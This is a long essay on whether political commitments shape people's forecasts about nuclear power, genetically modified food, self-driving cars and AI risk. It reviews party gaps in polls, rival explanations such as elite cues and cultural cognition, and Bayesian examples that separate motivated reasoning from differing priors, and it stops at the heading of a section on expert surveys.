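# Do Political Commitments Predict Technology Forecasts? Nuclear Power, Genetic Engineering, Self-Driving Cars and AI Risk

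## The claim and how it can be tested

Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert found in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) that when a Republican is president, economists with Republican ties forecast economic growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than economists with Democratic ties do. The Republican economists are less accurate in those years, so their extra optimism probably comes from their politics and not from better information.

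Forecasts about technology may follow politics. Engineers, campaigners and governments have argued for decades about how likely a nuclear reactor is to fail, whether genetically engineered crops are safe to eat and how soon cars will drive themselves. AI researchers now argue about advanced AI risk, the possibility that highly capable AI will cause catastrophic harm, including loss of human control or human extinction. In all of these disputes, some people suspect their opponents of reasoning backwards from an ideological commitment, meaning a settled political outlook or party identity held before considering the technology. How far the disagreements follow such commitments, and how far they follow evidence, differs by technology. The link to politics is strong in some cases, absent in others, and has sometimes changed direction.

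A fair test of an accusation of bias must be able to show that the accusation is wrong. This requires a clear idea of how unbiased people would respond to the same evidence, because they too can disagree for a long time.

### Arrival, impact and policy

An arrival forecast is a prediction of when, or whether, a technology will work or be in wide use. An impact forecast is a prediction of the harm or benefit it will bring. A policy preference is a view about what governments or companies should do. In *Automation in Everyday Life*, Smith and Anderson (2017) asked 4,135 American adults about each of these separately for driverless cars. On arrival, 56% expected most vehicles to be driverless in 10 to 49 years, 9% expected it sooner and 8% thought it would never happen. On impact, 39% expected fewer road deaths and injuries and 30% expected more. On policy, 87% favoured requiring a human in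 the driver's seat who could take over. At least 26% must therefore have expected fewer deaths and injuries and still favoured the requirement.

A policy preference depends partly on a forecast, but also on what a person values and whom they trust to carry the policy out. Suppose two people agree that a planned reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident and that the accident would cost $100 billion, which makes the expected loss $100 million. A new safety rule would remove the risk but delay the reactor by a year. If the first person puts the cost of the delay at $50 million and the second puts it at $200 million, the first will support the rule and the second will oppose it. If people who care a lot about cheap electricity tend to vote for one party, a pollster will find a political gap over nuclear safety rules among voters who expect the same number of accidents.

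Supporters of different parties can disagree widely about policy even when they are given the same forecast. Smith and Anderson asked people to imagine that robots and computers had become capable of doing many human jobs. In that case, 77% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favoured a guaranteed income for all Americans. The party gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer, was 39. The gap was 6 on limiting the number of jobs that businesses could hand to machines, which 60% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans favoured. Guaranteed income is part of an old argument about welfare, and the two parties would probably have disagreed about it whatever they thought of robots.

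Polls on AI similarly show a larger gap between the parties in what people want than in what they expect. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, defined expert-level AI as systems that pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. It found that 73% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans expected companies to develop it. For superhuman AI the figures were 65% and 67%. The comparison is rough because the two polls were nine months apart and asked quite different questions.

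People's answers on policy are still some guide to their forecasts of impact. *High-level machine intelligence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The better people expected such machines to be for humanity, the more they tended to support building them, with a correlation of 0.69. Expected impact therefore accounts statistically for about half of the variation in support (0.69² ≈ 0.48). But this relationship is ambiguous, because some people may support the machines because they expect good results, while others may say they expect good results because they like the idea of the machines.

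### Rival explanations

When a party gap does appear in a forecast, at least six explanations compete, and several of them involve no faulty reasoning.

Proxy politics means opposing or backing a technology as a stand-in for an older political quarrel, as Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter argued American opponents of nuclear power did. If this is right, the gap between political camps should depend on who builds the technology and who profits from it, and new safety data should do little to close it. *Identifying the domains of ideological similarities and differences in attitudes* (2020) loosely fits this idea. It drew on almost 50,000 visitors to a research website, who had rated 190 people, groups, objects and ideas. Other participants judged how far each item involved threat, complexity, morality, politics, religion or harm. Each of these six qualities was associated with larger differences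 between liberals and conservatives, but only politics still was after the researchers controlled for the other five. This result may be partly circular, since a topic may look political because liberals and conservatives already disagree about it. The ratings also measured likes and dislikes, not forecasts.

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, proposes in his theory of cultural cognition that people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their group. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, argues that an ordinary citizen's belief about climate change has no meaningful effect on the climate but can affect the citizen's standing among friends and neighbours, so it may be rational to adopt the group's belief. The theory predicts that people with opposed values will divide over a technology they have never heard of soon after they learn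 about it. Kahan's experiments looked for this division. The theory also seems to imply that the effect should weaken when mistakes have serious consequences for the person who makes them. The Republican economists are a difficult case for that implication because accurate forecasting is part of their job.

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party or commentator that tells followers which position their side takes. If elite cues explain the party gap, it should appear only after leaders take sides, and it should reverse if the leaders swap positions. Neither American party had a distinct position on genomics when Hochschild and Sen (2015) studied it in *Technology Optimism or Pessimism about Genomic Science*, and they expected the public to take its lead from experts instead. On AI, by contrast, Donald Trump has declared that the United States is in a race for global dominance, and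 Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that leadership in AI matters. That fits an elite cue, but a single survey cannot show whether Republican voters held the view before Trump voiced it.

People also differ in how much they trust companies and regulators. Someone who believes that regulators will catch a dangerous product in time will forecast less harm from it, even if they have no interest in politics. Henderson and Gebharter's *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* uses a mathematical model to show that two people who receive the same evidence can come to disagree more solely because they started with different views of how reliable its source was. Trust also varies by party. In a CBS News poll, most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. If trust causes the party gap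 in forecasts, the gap should be wider for forecasts of a technology's impact than for forecasts of its arrival, and it should shift when the other party takes the White House.

A party gap in forecasts can come from occupation and self-interest, because some jobs attract more people from one party. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, compared with 39% of technology workers in general. Those workers know more about AI than most people and also stand to gain from it, and a survey cannot easily separate the effects of knowledge and self-interest. Hochschild and Sen had a similar difficulty with about 750 articles on genomics, in which academics in the more liberal or humanities-oriented disciplines tended to be less optimistic than those in the more conservative or scientific ones. A sociologist may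 distrust genetic explanations out of left-wing conviction, or because sociologists have explained behaviour by social conditions for a century. If occupation is the cause, the party gap should shrink when researchers compare people in the same line of work.

The last possibility is that people start from different priors. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence, and it comes from what they have experienced and read. Smith and Anderson found that 57% of workers who had already lost a job, pay or hours to automation expected machines to do most of their own job or profession within their lifetimes, compared with 28% of other workers. That gap can be explained without politics. If different priors fully explain the disagreement, people on both sides should respond to the same news in the same way.

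### A worked example

Suppose an optimist gives an 80% chance that driverless cars will be common in ten years, and a sceptic gives 20%. A driverless taxi service then runs for a year in a difficult city without a serious accident. Both judge that such a year is three times more probable if driverless cars are going to be common than if they are not. That number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is easiest to apply in odds:

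new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The optimist's 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which multiplied by 3 become 12 to 1, or about 92%. The sceptic's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, which become 3 to 4, or about 43%. The gap between them falls from 60 points to 49. They still disagree about whether driverless cars are likely, and neither has reasoned badly. Three independent pieces of evidence like this one would take them from 80% and 20% to 99% and 87%.

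The gap need not shrink at every step. In an example of Kahan's, two people read a study on whether humans cause global warming and both give it a likelihood ratio of 3. One raises their probability that humans are the cause from 33% to 60%, and the other from 1% to 3%, so the gap between them grows from 32 points to 57. A pollster who recorded only whether each person agreed would see one change sides and the other stay put. Kahan adds that some participants may already have known the study, and they would rightly not move at all, because they had already taken it into account. The political scientist John Bullock argues that learning need not bring even perfect Bayesians into agreement, and that disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias.

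Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. In the example, it would show in the likelihood ratios. If the sceptic dislikes the companies that build driverless cars, decides that the safe year was luck and gives it a ratio of 1, the sceptic stays at 20% while the optimist rises to 92%, and the gap grows to 72 points. A string of crashes that is three times more probable if driverless cars are not going to be common would be equally strong evidence in the other direction. Two people who weighed both pieces of evidence fairly would end up where they began, because the two cancel. If the optimist dismisses the crashes as the sceptic dismissed the safe year, the same balanced evidence drives them apart.

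| | Before | After the safe year | After the crashes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist, even-handed | 80% | 92% | 80% |
| Sceptic, even-handed | 20% | 43% | 20% |
| Optimist, motivated | 80% | 92% | 92% |
| Sceptic, motivated | 20% | 20% | 8% |

Outside a textbook, nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem does not supply it. The sceptic may have had an honest reason for giving the safe year a ratio of 1, perhaps that the company chose which figures to publish. Kahan also separates motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, in which a person judges evidence by whether it agrees with what they already believe. The two are hard to tell apart because someone who follows the group will usually have believed the group's view beforehand. Jern, Chang and Kemp show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) that people can move in opposite directions on the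 same news without being biased. For example, if a regulator suspends a driverless taxi service, someone who thinks regulators act only on real danger will take it as a bad sign for the technology, while someone who thinks they protect taxi drivers from serious competition may take it as a good one.

### Four signs that politics shapes a forecast

If the claim is true, politics should predict forecasts even among people with the same knowledge and the same kind of job. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do, and 86% of high scorers expected expert-level AI to arrive, compared with 59% of low scorers. That 27-point gap is much larger than the 1-point gap between the parties, so anyone comparing groups that differ in both knowledge and politics could easily mistake an effect of knowledge for an effect of politics. But if people choose their news by its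 politics, then politics partly determines what they know, and adjusting for knowledge also removes some of the effect of politics.

If political commitments predict technology forecasts, the same people should take matching sides on unrelated technologies. Kahan notes that whether humans are heating the earth and whether concealed handguns raise crime rest on wholly distinct bodies of evidence, so there is no logical reason for people's answers to go together. Reactor accident records likewise have nothing to do with feeding trials of engineered maize. But matching views can also have a nonpolitical cause. People who think that inventors always exaggerate will doubt every new technology, whatever their party. Hochschild and Sen observe that aversion to technological risk does not map onto left and right. Stronger evidence would come from people who doubt the technologies that their political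 opponents favour and believe in the ones that their allies favour, because a general distrust of inventors cannot explain both.

A third sign is that people update too little on unwelcome evidence. Measuring this requires knowing how much they should have updated. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) avoids this problem by measuring trust instead. Participants first guess a number that they think the true value is equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message that the true value is higher, or lower, than their guess, and judge whether the message came from a reliable source. Since they considered both messages equally likely, an unbiased person would trust them equally, and extra trust in the politically welcome message points to motivated reasoning. *Bayesian or biased?* compares people's revised beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark and finds that people who do better on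 a test of analytic thinking end up closer to it. That counts against the idea that clever people are merely better at defending their side.

Finally, errors should lean in the convenient direction. A forecaster without a political bias should err about as often on the side that helps their cause as on the side that hurts it. Neither a single wrong forecast nor one person's record is enough for this test. For example, the transport analyst Randal O'Toole made forecasts for driverless cars that suited his long-standing case against rail transit, but he is only one person. The economists provide a better test because there are many of them and their forecasts come due quickly. Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025) covers data from 1986 to 2023 and identifies each forecaster's politics from campaign donations, voter registration and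 employment history. Under Democratic presidents, Republican and Democratic forecasters predicted about the same growth.

The bias appears in forecasts of growth but not of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. Kay and colleagues explain this with a model in which forecasters combine noisy data with a prior that politics has influenced. Suppose politics leads one economist to expect 3% growth and another to expect 2%, and both see data that point to 2.5%. If each gives the data a weight of 0.65 and the prior a weight of 0.35, their forecasts end up 0.35 points apart. With clearer data and a weight of 0.95, the difference is 0.05. The economists in this model treat the data honestly, and politics affects only their priors. Errors that suit a forecaster's politics can therefore occur without motivated reasoning, so the two need separate tests. The model also suggests that politics could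 have considerable influence on forecasts about a technology that nobody has built yet, since the data on it are far noisier than the data on growth.

### What each kind of study can show

Public surveys can measure a party gap and, if repeated, show when it appeared. They are poor at identifying causes, since all six explanations can produce the same gap on a given day. Respondents may also give the answer that supports their party without quite believing it, a problem that Bullock and Lenz (2019) review in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*. Questions about a distant technology seem especially open to this, because a wrong answer has no consequences for the respondent.

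Surveys of experts remove most of the difference in knowledge, so a party gap that remains among specialists is harder to put down to ignorance. But people choose their professions, and may do so partly for political reasons. GovAI's figures give an idea of how much training alone might alter a forecast. Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave an average probability of 69% that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2068, and other respondents gave 81%. The sample included only 195 people with such degrees, too few to divide reliably by party.

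Experiments are the best way to find a cause, because the researcher randomly assigns what each person sees. Kahan credits a 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper with coming close to the right design. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty summaries of deterrence research with the same methods but different results. Each side rated the research more highly when it agreed with them. Under Kahan's stricter standard, researchers should show different people the same piece of evidence, vary only whether it suits their group, and check whether people give it different weight as a result.

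Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, doubt that even experiments that switch a study's result, or the party that endorses it, are enough to identify politically motivated reasoning. The switch changes more than the study's political appeal. A result looks less plausible to people if it contradicts a firm prior belief, and a party's endorsement is weaker evidence to people who have a reason to distrust that party. This objection is strong for familiar disputes such as nuclear power. It is weaker for a technology that participants have never heard of, because they have no settled prior belief about it, although they may still trust some sources more than others. In either case, an experiment records how people respond in half an hour to a text that someone else chose, and years of reading the news may not have the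 same effect.

Researchers can tell who was wrong, and in which direction, only by checking past forecasts against what happened. This test needs many forecasts that are precise enough to score, from people whose politics researchers can establish independently. The growth forecasts meet those conditions, but very few technology forecasts do. Many technology forecasts are vague about dates, and people are more likely to quote the bold ones that failed than the cautious ones that came true. Forecasts of advanced AI risk are the hardest to test this way. Nobody will be able to score a prediction of human extinction after it comes true, so a test has to use nearer events that the two sides predict differently.

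## What surveys of the public show about nuclear power, genetic engineering and self-driving cars

Americans divide by party over nuclear power but hardly at all over genetically modified food. Conservatives were warier of self-driving cars in surveys from a few years ago, but progressives were the warier side in San Francisco in 2026. Most polls on these technologies measure policy preferences. Pollsters often ask whether people want more reactors but rarely how likely they think a reactor is to fail. For self-driving cars, though, pollsters have also asked when people expect them to be common.

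### Nuclear power

Until about 1977, polls consistently found that 70% to 80% of Americans supported nuclear power, according to *Nuclear Cognition*, de Kirby and Nordhaus's review of fifty years of research. Support fell steeply around the time of the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and some polls in the later 1980s found it below 40%. Since the early 1990s it has mostly stayed near 50%. De Kirby and Nordhaus want more nuclear power, which may affect their account of why people oppose it, but the poll figures come from surveys by others.

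They argue that the public divided because its leaders had divided first. They rely on the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who worked out the order of events. Some experts questioned the safety of reactors, the press covered the dissent more and became more critical, Congress and the courts took up the issue, and public opinion turned only after that. The dissenters also connected reactors to a wider complaint about corporate power. At an anti-nuclear rally in 1979, the biologist Barry Commoner asked "Who controls our resources?" and blamed the electric utilities and the oil companies. Republican presidents took the other side. Ronald Reagan raised federal spending on nuclear energy by nearly 40% while cutting spending on solar power and conservation by two-thirds. Voters who knew nothing about reactors could have learned from these disputes which party favored nuclear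 power.

That sequence fits the idea that people took cues from political elites. But the accidents happened in the same years, and a partial meltdown is itself evidence about safety. *Hard Issues, Core Values and Vertical Constraint* (1993), which uses a survey from 1989 and 1990, concludes that the public understood nuclear power through the same values that activists and politicians had attached to it, and that people who followed politics closely were more polarized along those values. If the accidents alone had changed people's minds, the most attentive people on both sides should have moved in the same direction. They would have moved apart if following politics mainly taught them their own side's view of the accidents.

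De Kirby and Nordhaus show that the party gap stayed about the same size from 2008 to 2018, although the parties moved further apart on climate change. In 2018, 53% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats favoured expanding nuclear power, a gap of 14 points. Support in the two parties also rose and fell together, as it would if they had different priors but interpreted the news in the same way. Gupta and colleagues, whose work de Kirby and Nordhaus cite, analysed nearly half a century of polls and found that worries about energy security explained about as much of the variation in support as the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima combined.

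Recent US polls show gaps of 10 to 28 points between Republicans and Democrats on nuclear power. The largest is in Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, from March 2025, when 61% of adults favoured using nuclear energy for electricity. A year later, Gallup asked roughly 1,000 adults whether the country should put more, less or about the same emphasis on each of six energy sources. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), the gap is narrowest on nuclear power, at 10 points, compared with 59 on wind. Pew Research Center asked about expanding nuclear power in April and May 2025, and Kennedy and Kikuchi describe a question about the federal government's role from Pew's March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults.

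| Poll | Question | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2025 | Favour the use of nuclear energy | 74% | 46% | 28 |
| Pew Research Center, April–May 2025 | Favour expanding nuclear power | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| Gallup, March 2026 | Want more emphasis on nuclear power | 52% | 42% | 10 |
| Gallup, March 2026 | Favour a nuclear plant in their own area | 59% | 40% | 19 |
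| Kennedy and Kikuchi, March 2026 | Government should encourage nuclear power | 54% | 38% | 16 |

The two Gallup polls asked different questions, so they do not show that the parties converged by 18 points in a year. Someone can favour nuclear power and think the country already puts enough emphasis on it. In Gallup's *The Environment* (2026), 33% of Republicans wanted the same emphasis as now, and many of them would presumably have counted as supporters in 2025. The parties differed by 14 points on wanting less emphasis (31% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans). These gaps are also subject to sampling error. Gallup gives a margin of 6 points either way for a sample of 500, so a gap between two groups of about 500 is uncertain by roughly 8 points.

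Democrats have become more favourable to nuclear power, but whether the gap with Republicans has narrowed also depends on the question. Between 2021 and 2026 the share of Democrats who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power rose by 10 points, to 42%, while Republican support rose slightly, so the gap on this question has probably narrowed. Pew found that support for expanding nuclear power rose from 39% in 2018 to 52% in 2025 among Democrats and from 53% to 69% among Republicans, so the gap grew slightly, from 14 points to 17. On whether the government should encourage nuclear power, the gap grew from 10 points in 2022 to 16 in 2026, and Kennedy and Kikuchi note that the whole increase among Democrats came between 2022 and 2023. Overall, both parties seem to have become more favourable, and the distance between them does not seem to have changed much.

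Men and women differ more over nuclear power than the parties do. In the 2026 poll, 61% of men and 31% of women wanted more emphasis on it. De Kirby and Nordhaus trace a gap of about 19 points back to the mid-1970s. Kahan attributes most of the gap to cultural values, because men, especially white men, are more likely to have a hierarchical and individualist outlook, which goes with less worry about environmental risk. But Kahan also found that men worried less than women with equally hierarchical values. Party loyalty cannot explain the gap among Republicans in a 2019 Pew survey, in which 70% of men and 46% of women favoured expanding nuclear power.

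American politicians cannot fully explain the political divide either, because it also appears in countries with other parties and leaders. Clulow, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *Political ideology and public views of the energy transition*, analysed online surveys of 2,383 Australians and 2,028 Britons from 2017. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that nuclear power was an option for their country's future energy needs. The average was 3.67 in Australia, which bans nuclear power, and 4.03 in the UK, which gets nearly a fifth of its electricity from it. The researchers gave each respondent the manifesto score of the party they had voted for, on a scale from −25 on the left to 25 on the right.

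Each point further right on the manifesto scale was associated with 0.02 more support for nuclear power in Australia and 0.05 more in the UK. The British Conservative and Labour manifestos were 5.6 points apart, and those of Australia's two largest parties, Liberal and Labor, were 15.6 points apart. In each country, this implies a difference of about 0.3 between the two parties' voters. Sex again mattered more, with women scoring 0.45 lower than men in Australia and 0.72 lower in the UK. The estimates for politics are probably too low, because the researchers held constant people's beliefs about the causes of climate change. People who blamed humans for climate change were less favourable to nuclear power, and left-wing voters are more likely to blame humans.

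### Genetic engineering

Like nuclear power, genetically modified food is a complicated technology that large companies sell, activists have campaigned against, and most scientists think is safe. Yet American surveys show almost no sign that people on the left oppose it as they do nuclear power. This suggests that distrust of big business alone doesn't explain their opposition to nuclear power.

The clearest evidence comes from Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, which used the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a large national survey of American adults. The study covered opinion on stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution, climate change, nanotechnology and genetically modified food. For each subject, it estimated how strongly agreement with the scientific evidence was associated with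 political outlook, which respondents rated on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, after controlling for religion, education, knowledge of science, age, sex and race.

Each step towards the conservative end of the political scale went with 24% lower odds of accepting human evolution and 17% lower odds of accepting the Big Bang. It went with only 8% lower odds of being willing to eat genetically modified food, a difference that chance could easily have produced. Conservatives were slightly warier of the food, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of big business shaped people's views. But only 835 people answered this question, all in 2006, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 18% lower odds to 4% higher. The survey therefore shows that any divide in 2006 was modest, but it cannot rule one out.

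Drummond and Fischhoff then tested whether the political divide was wider among people who had more education, had taken science courses or scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge. They let the effect of politics in their models vary with each measure. On stem cells, evolution and climate change, the divide was wider among people who had taken science courses and people who scored well on the test. On genetically modified food and nanotechnology, it did not widen with any of these measures. The survey also tested specific knowledge of nanotechnology and climate change, and the political divide on those subjects did not vary with the scores.

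Drummond and Fischhoff offer three explanations for the wider gap among educated people. Educated people may be better at finding arguments for what they already want to believe, education may raise their confidence faster than their knowledge, or, more simply, they may be more likely to know which side their political or religious community has taken. The third explanation accounts well for genetically modified food, because in 2006 neither community had taken a side that an educated person could know about. It also fits the finding that attentive citizens divided most over nuclear power in 1989 and 1990. The wider gap does not prove that educated people reason with more bias, since *Bayesian or biased?* found that better analytic thinkers came closer to an unbiased benchmark. The comparison is also between different people at a single time, so it cannot show that education made anyone more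 partisan.

Drummond and Fischhoff say that the survey questions were imperfect. The question about genetically modified food asked only about eating it, so people could not express worry about the effect of modified crops on wild plants. The climate question told people to assume that climate change was happening. Drummond and Fischhoff also warn that opinion may have shifted since 2010.

Kahan goes further and argues that Americans hardly have opinions about genetically modified food. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind cultural cognition theory, Kahan says that ordinary Americans eat huge quantities of this food without knowing it, and that most make up an answer when a pollster asks whether they fear it. Kahan's own survey data from 2015 support this. People with higher science comprehension rated the risk lower on both the left and the right, but science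 comprehension accounted for less than 2% of the variation, and no other personal characteristic accounted for much more. Pew's analysis of its own poll likewise found no meaningful connection between views of the risk and either political ideology or religion.

Ignorance alone does not explain the missing party gap on genetically modified crops, however. De Kirby and Nordhaus say that most people think about nuclear power only when a pollster asks, yet Republicans and Democrats still answer differently. A likelier explanation is that even uninformed Democrats have heard that nuclear power belongs to the other side, but have heard nothing similar about modified maize. If so, technologies become partisan because politicians and campaigners link them to one side, rather than because of any special quality they have.

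Kahan uses Europe as a comparison. Citing the risk researcher Melissa Finucane, he says modified food has caused a bitter public dispute there between people with opposed cultural outlooks. The same crops and largely the same safety studies were available on both continents, so the difference must come from something else, such as the press, the campaigns or how much people trusted food regulators. Kahan's comparison therefore supports the claim that a dispute over risk can depend on where people live. It does not establish that European opinion follows left and right, because a division by cultural outlook is not the same as a party gap. A European Green and a European nationalist, for example, could both reject modified food for opposite reasons.

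### Self-driving cars

The first surveys to compare political groups found that conservatives were more worried about self-driving cars. *The Ideological Divide in Public Perceptions of Self-driving Cars* (Peng, 2020) analysed a nationally representative American panel and found that conservatives and Republicans were more concerned than liberals and Democrats and more supportive of restrictive regulation. Most of the difference came from social conservatism, meaning traditional views on moral and cultural matters. People who knew more about the cars or about science were less worried, but this effect was weaker among social conservatives, who Peng suggests may interpret new information to fit their worldview.

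In a telephone survey in Michigan in autumn 2017, 30% of conservatives said that they would ride in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 44% of moderates and 48% of liberals. *The politics of new driving technologies* (Mack, Miller and colleagues, 2021) analysed the answers of 776 people. Conservatives stood out most for disliking the thought of not being able to drive the way they wanted. They rated this concern 2.92 on a four-point scale, against 2.41 for liberals. They were no more worried than liberals about learning to use the vehicles. When the researchers held constant the benefits and concerns that people reported, the effect of ideology largely disappeared. This suggests that ideology affects willingness to ride by shaping people's views of what the cars will do, though people may instead have disliked the idea first and then chosen concerns to match.

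In San Francisco, where driverless taxis are a common sight, the results of a 2026 poll were nearly the opposite. The San Francisco Chronicle surveyed 1,077 registered voters that May, in a poll republished by Mass Transit, and 42% called self-driving cars a good thing while 18% called them a bad one. Progressives were the most sceptical, with 25% in favour, 30% against and 43% undecided. Among moderates, 54% were in favour and 10% against. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport chief, was not surprised, since progressives tend to be suspicious of any technology that threatens jobs, and unions representing ride-hail drivers lobby for tighter limits on the taxis. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, thought progressives might also distrust the taxis' owners, which include Alphabet and Amazon, or dislike AI.

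These two kinds of objection could coexist. A social conservative in Michigan may not want to give up the steering wheel, and a progressive in San Francisco may not want a large company to replace taxi drivers. If both groups are wary, a national poll that divides people only into Democrats and Republicans may show little difference between them. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), the largest recent national poll that divides people this way, found little difference. In its survey of 1,112 adult citizens from 1 to 5 May, 67% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans were very or somewhat worried about the use of driverless cars.

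The differences YouGov did find ran in the opposite direction from Peng's. Among Democrats, 76% supported more regulation and 38% expected driverless cars to increase the number of people killed or injured on the roads, compared with 66% and 31% of Republicans. On the question about deaths and injuries, the gap was only one percentage point between people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and those who voted for Donald Trump. A reversal since 2020 is plausible but unproven, because nobody has asked comparable samples the same question in both periods.

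YouGov also asked when, if ever, people expected driverless cars to become widespread on American roads. Among Democrats, 25% expected this to happen between 2026 and 2049, compared with 30% of Republicans. In each party, another 4% said the cars were already widespread and 12% said they never would be. The differences by sex, education and income were more than twice as large as the five-point gap between the parties. The 2026 to 2049 period was chosen by 31% of men and 20% of women, by 34% of people with a college degree and 21% of people without one, and by 36% of people with a family income of at least $100,000 and 24% of those with less than $50,000.

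Much of the difference between the parties comes from people who were not sure. They made up 27% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans. The last column of the table leaves them out.

| Group | Already widespread or by 2049 | Never | Not sure | Already or by 2049, among those who gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 29% | 12% | 27% | 40% |
| Republicans | 34% | 12% | 20% | 43% |
| Men | 36% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
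| Women | 24% | 15% | 32% | 35% |
| College degree | 38% | 10% | 21% | 48% |
| No college degree | 26% | 14% | 29% | 37% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 39% | 10% | 19% | 48% |
| Income under $50,000 | 30% | 13% | 31% | 43% |

Among people who gave an answer, the party gap falls from 5 points to about 3 and the income gap falls to 5, while the gaps by sex and education stay near 10. The sample included only 396 Democrats and 319 Republicans, so chance alone could produce a party gap of up to about 9 points. Harris and Trump voters were again almost identical, with 28% and 27% choosing 2026 to 2049. Self-driving cars are the only one of the three technologies for which pollsters have compared Democrats' and Republicans' forecasts of when the technology will arrive, and they have found almost no political difference.

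Gallup asked Americans a similar question in October 2025. In *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, James reports that 31% expected driverless cars to be in common use within five years, up from 19% in 2018, and another 34% expected it in six to ten years. Answers were statistically similar across most demographic groups, but people aged 30 to 49, people with higher incomes and people of colour were more likely to expect the cars within five years. James does not mention party, so the article doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats differed.

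The two polls show how much forecasts of arrival depend on the wording of the question and the answers offered. Nearly two-thirds of Gallup's respondents expected driverless cars to be common by about 2035. Seven months later, 30% of YouGov's respondents expected them to be widespread by 2049 or thought they already were. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in seven months. "Widespread" is a higher standard than "commonly used", YouGov offered dates as late as 2200 and beyond, and 26% of its respondents were not sure. The difference of roughly 35 points between the two results is about seven times the party gap in YouGov's poll, so any comparison of the parties' forecasts has to come from one question in one survey.

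Gallup's polls also found that more people expected driverless cars to arrive soon in 2025 than had in 2018. Over the same period, however, the share who thought the roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars rose from 47% to 58%.

### Cause, conviction and reasoning

In Gallup's March 2025 poll, 52% of Americans were "somewhat" in favour of or "somewhat" opposed to nuclear power, and 44% felt strongly either way. Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that has long polled for the nuclear industry, calls people in the first group fence-sitters and describes the polarization of opinion as a myth. It reports that people strongly in favour outnumber people strongly opposed by 6 to 1, while in Gallup's figures the ratio is about 2 to 1. But the gap between the parties can be wide even if few people feel strongly, as long as most Republicans lean slightly one way and most Democrats lean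 slightly the other.

Loosely held opinions can also contradict one another. De Kirby and Nordhaus describe a survey in which nearly 20% of the people who opposed nuclear power later said they wanted the country to rely on it more. In another, researchers told people that nuclear power supplied about 20% of American electricity and asked what the share should be, and the average answer was 19.9%. Support also rises when the question mentions generating electricity. Part of the party gap in answers like these may come from people guessing what a Republican or a Democrat ought to think, and they could change their answers quickly if their party's leaders changed position. The percentages count someone who has read about reactors for years the same as someone who first heard of the subject a minute ago.

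Surveys are also weak evidence about whether the politics or the opinion came first. Clulow and colleagues note that voters may take their view of energy from their party or may choose a party that already shares it. Trends over time are also hard to interpret because Gallup interviews a new sample of people every year. Republican support for nuclear energy rose by 12 points between 2023 and 2025. Some Republicans may have changed their minds, but people who already liked nuclear power may have become Republicans, or some who disliked it may have left the party. Only a panel, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, can separate these explanations, and few of the surveys on these technologies are panels.

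In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had not (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). This difference is far larger than any party gap on driverless cars. A ride may well reassure people, but nervous people also avoid riding, so the survey cannot show how much of the difference the ride caused.

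A mistake of fact can create a party gap. In one survey that de Kirby and Nordhaus cite, 56% of Americans thought nuclear power was at least a moderate cause of climate change, although reactors emit no greenhouse gases as they run. Someone who believes this and cares about the climate has a consistent reason to oppose reactors. Democrats worry more about the climate, so the mistake would produce more opposition among them even if both parties were equally misinformed. A pollster who asked only about support would record this gap as a political difference, but correcting the mistake would shrink it.

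People can also give the same answer for different reasons. In a YouGov survey, 12% of each party said driverless cars would never be widespread, but YouGov did not ask them why. Some may think the software will never cope with snow, others may expect unions and city councils to keep the cars off the road, and others may simply dislike the companies. Only the last group would be answering from their politics instead of making a forecast. Those who expect unions and city councils to block the cars would be making a reasonable forecast about politics.

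## What surveys of scientists, journalists and officials show

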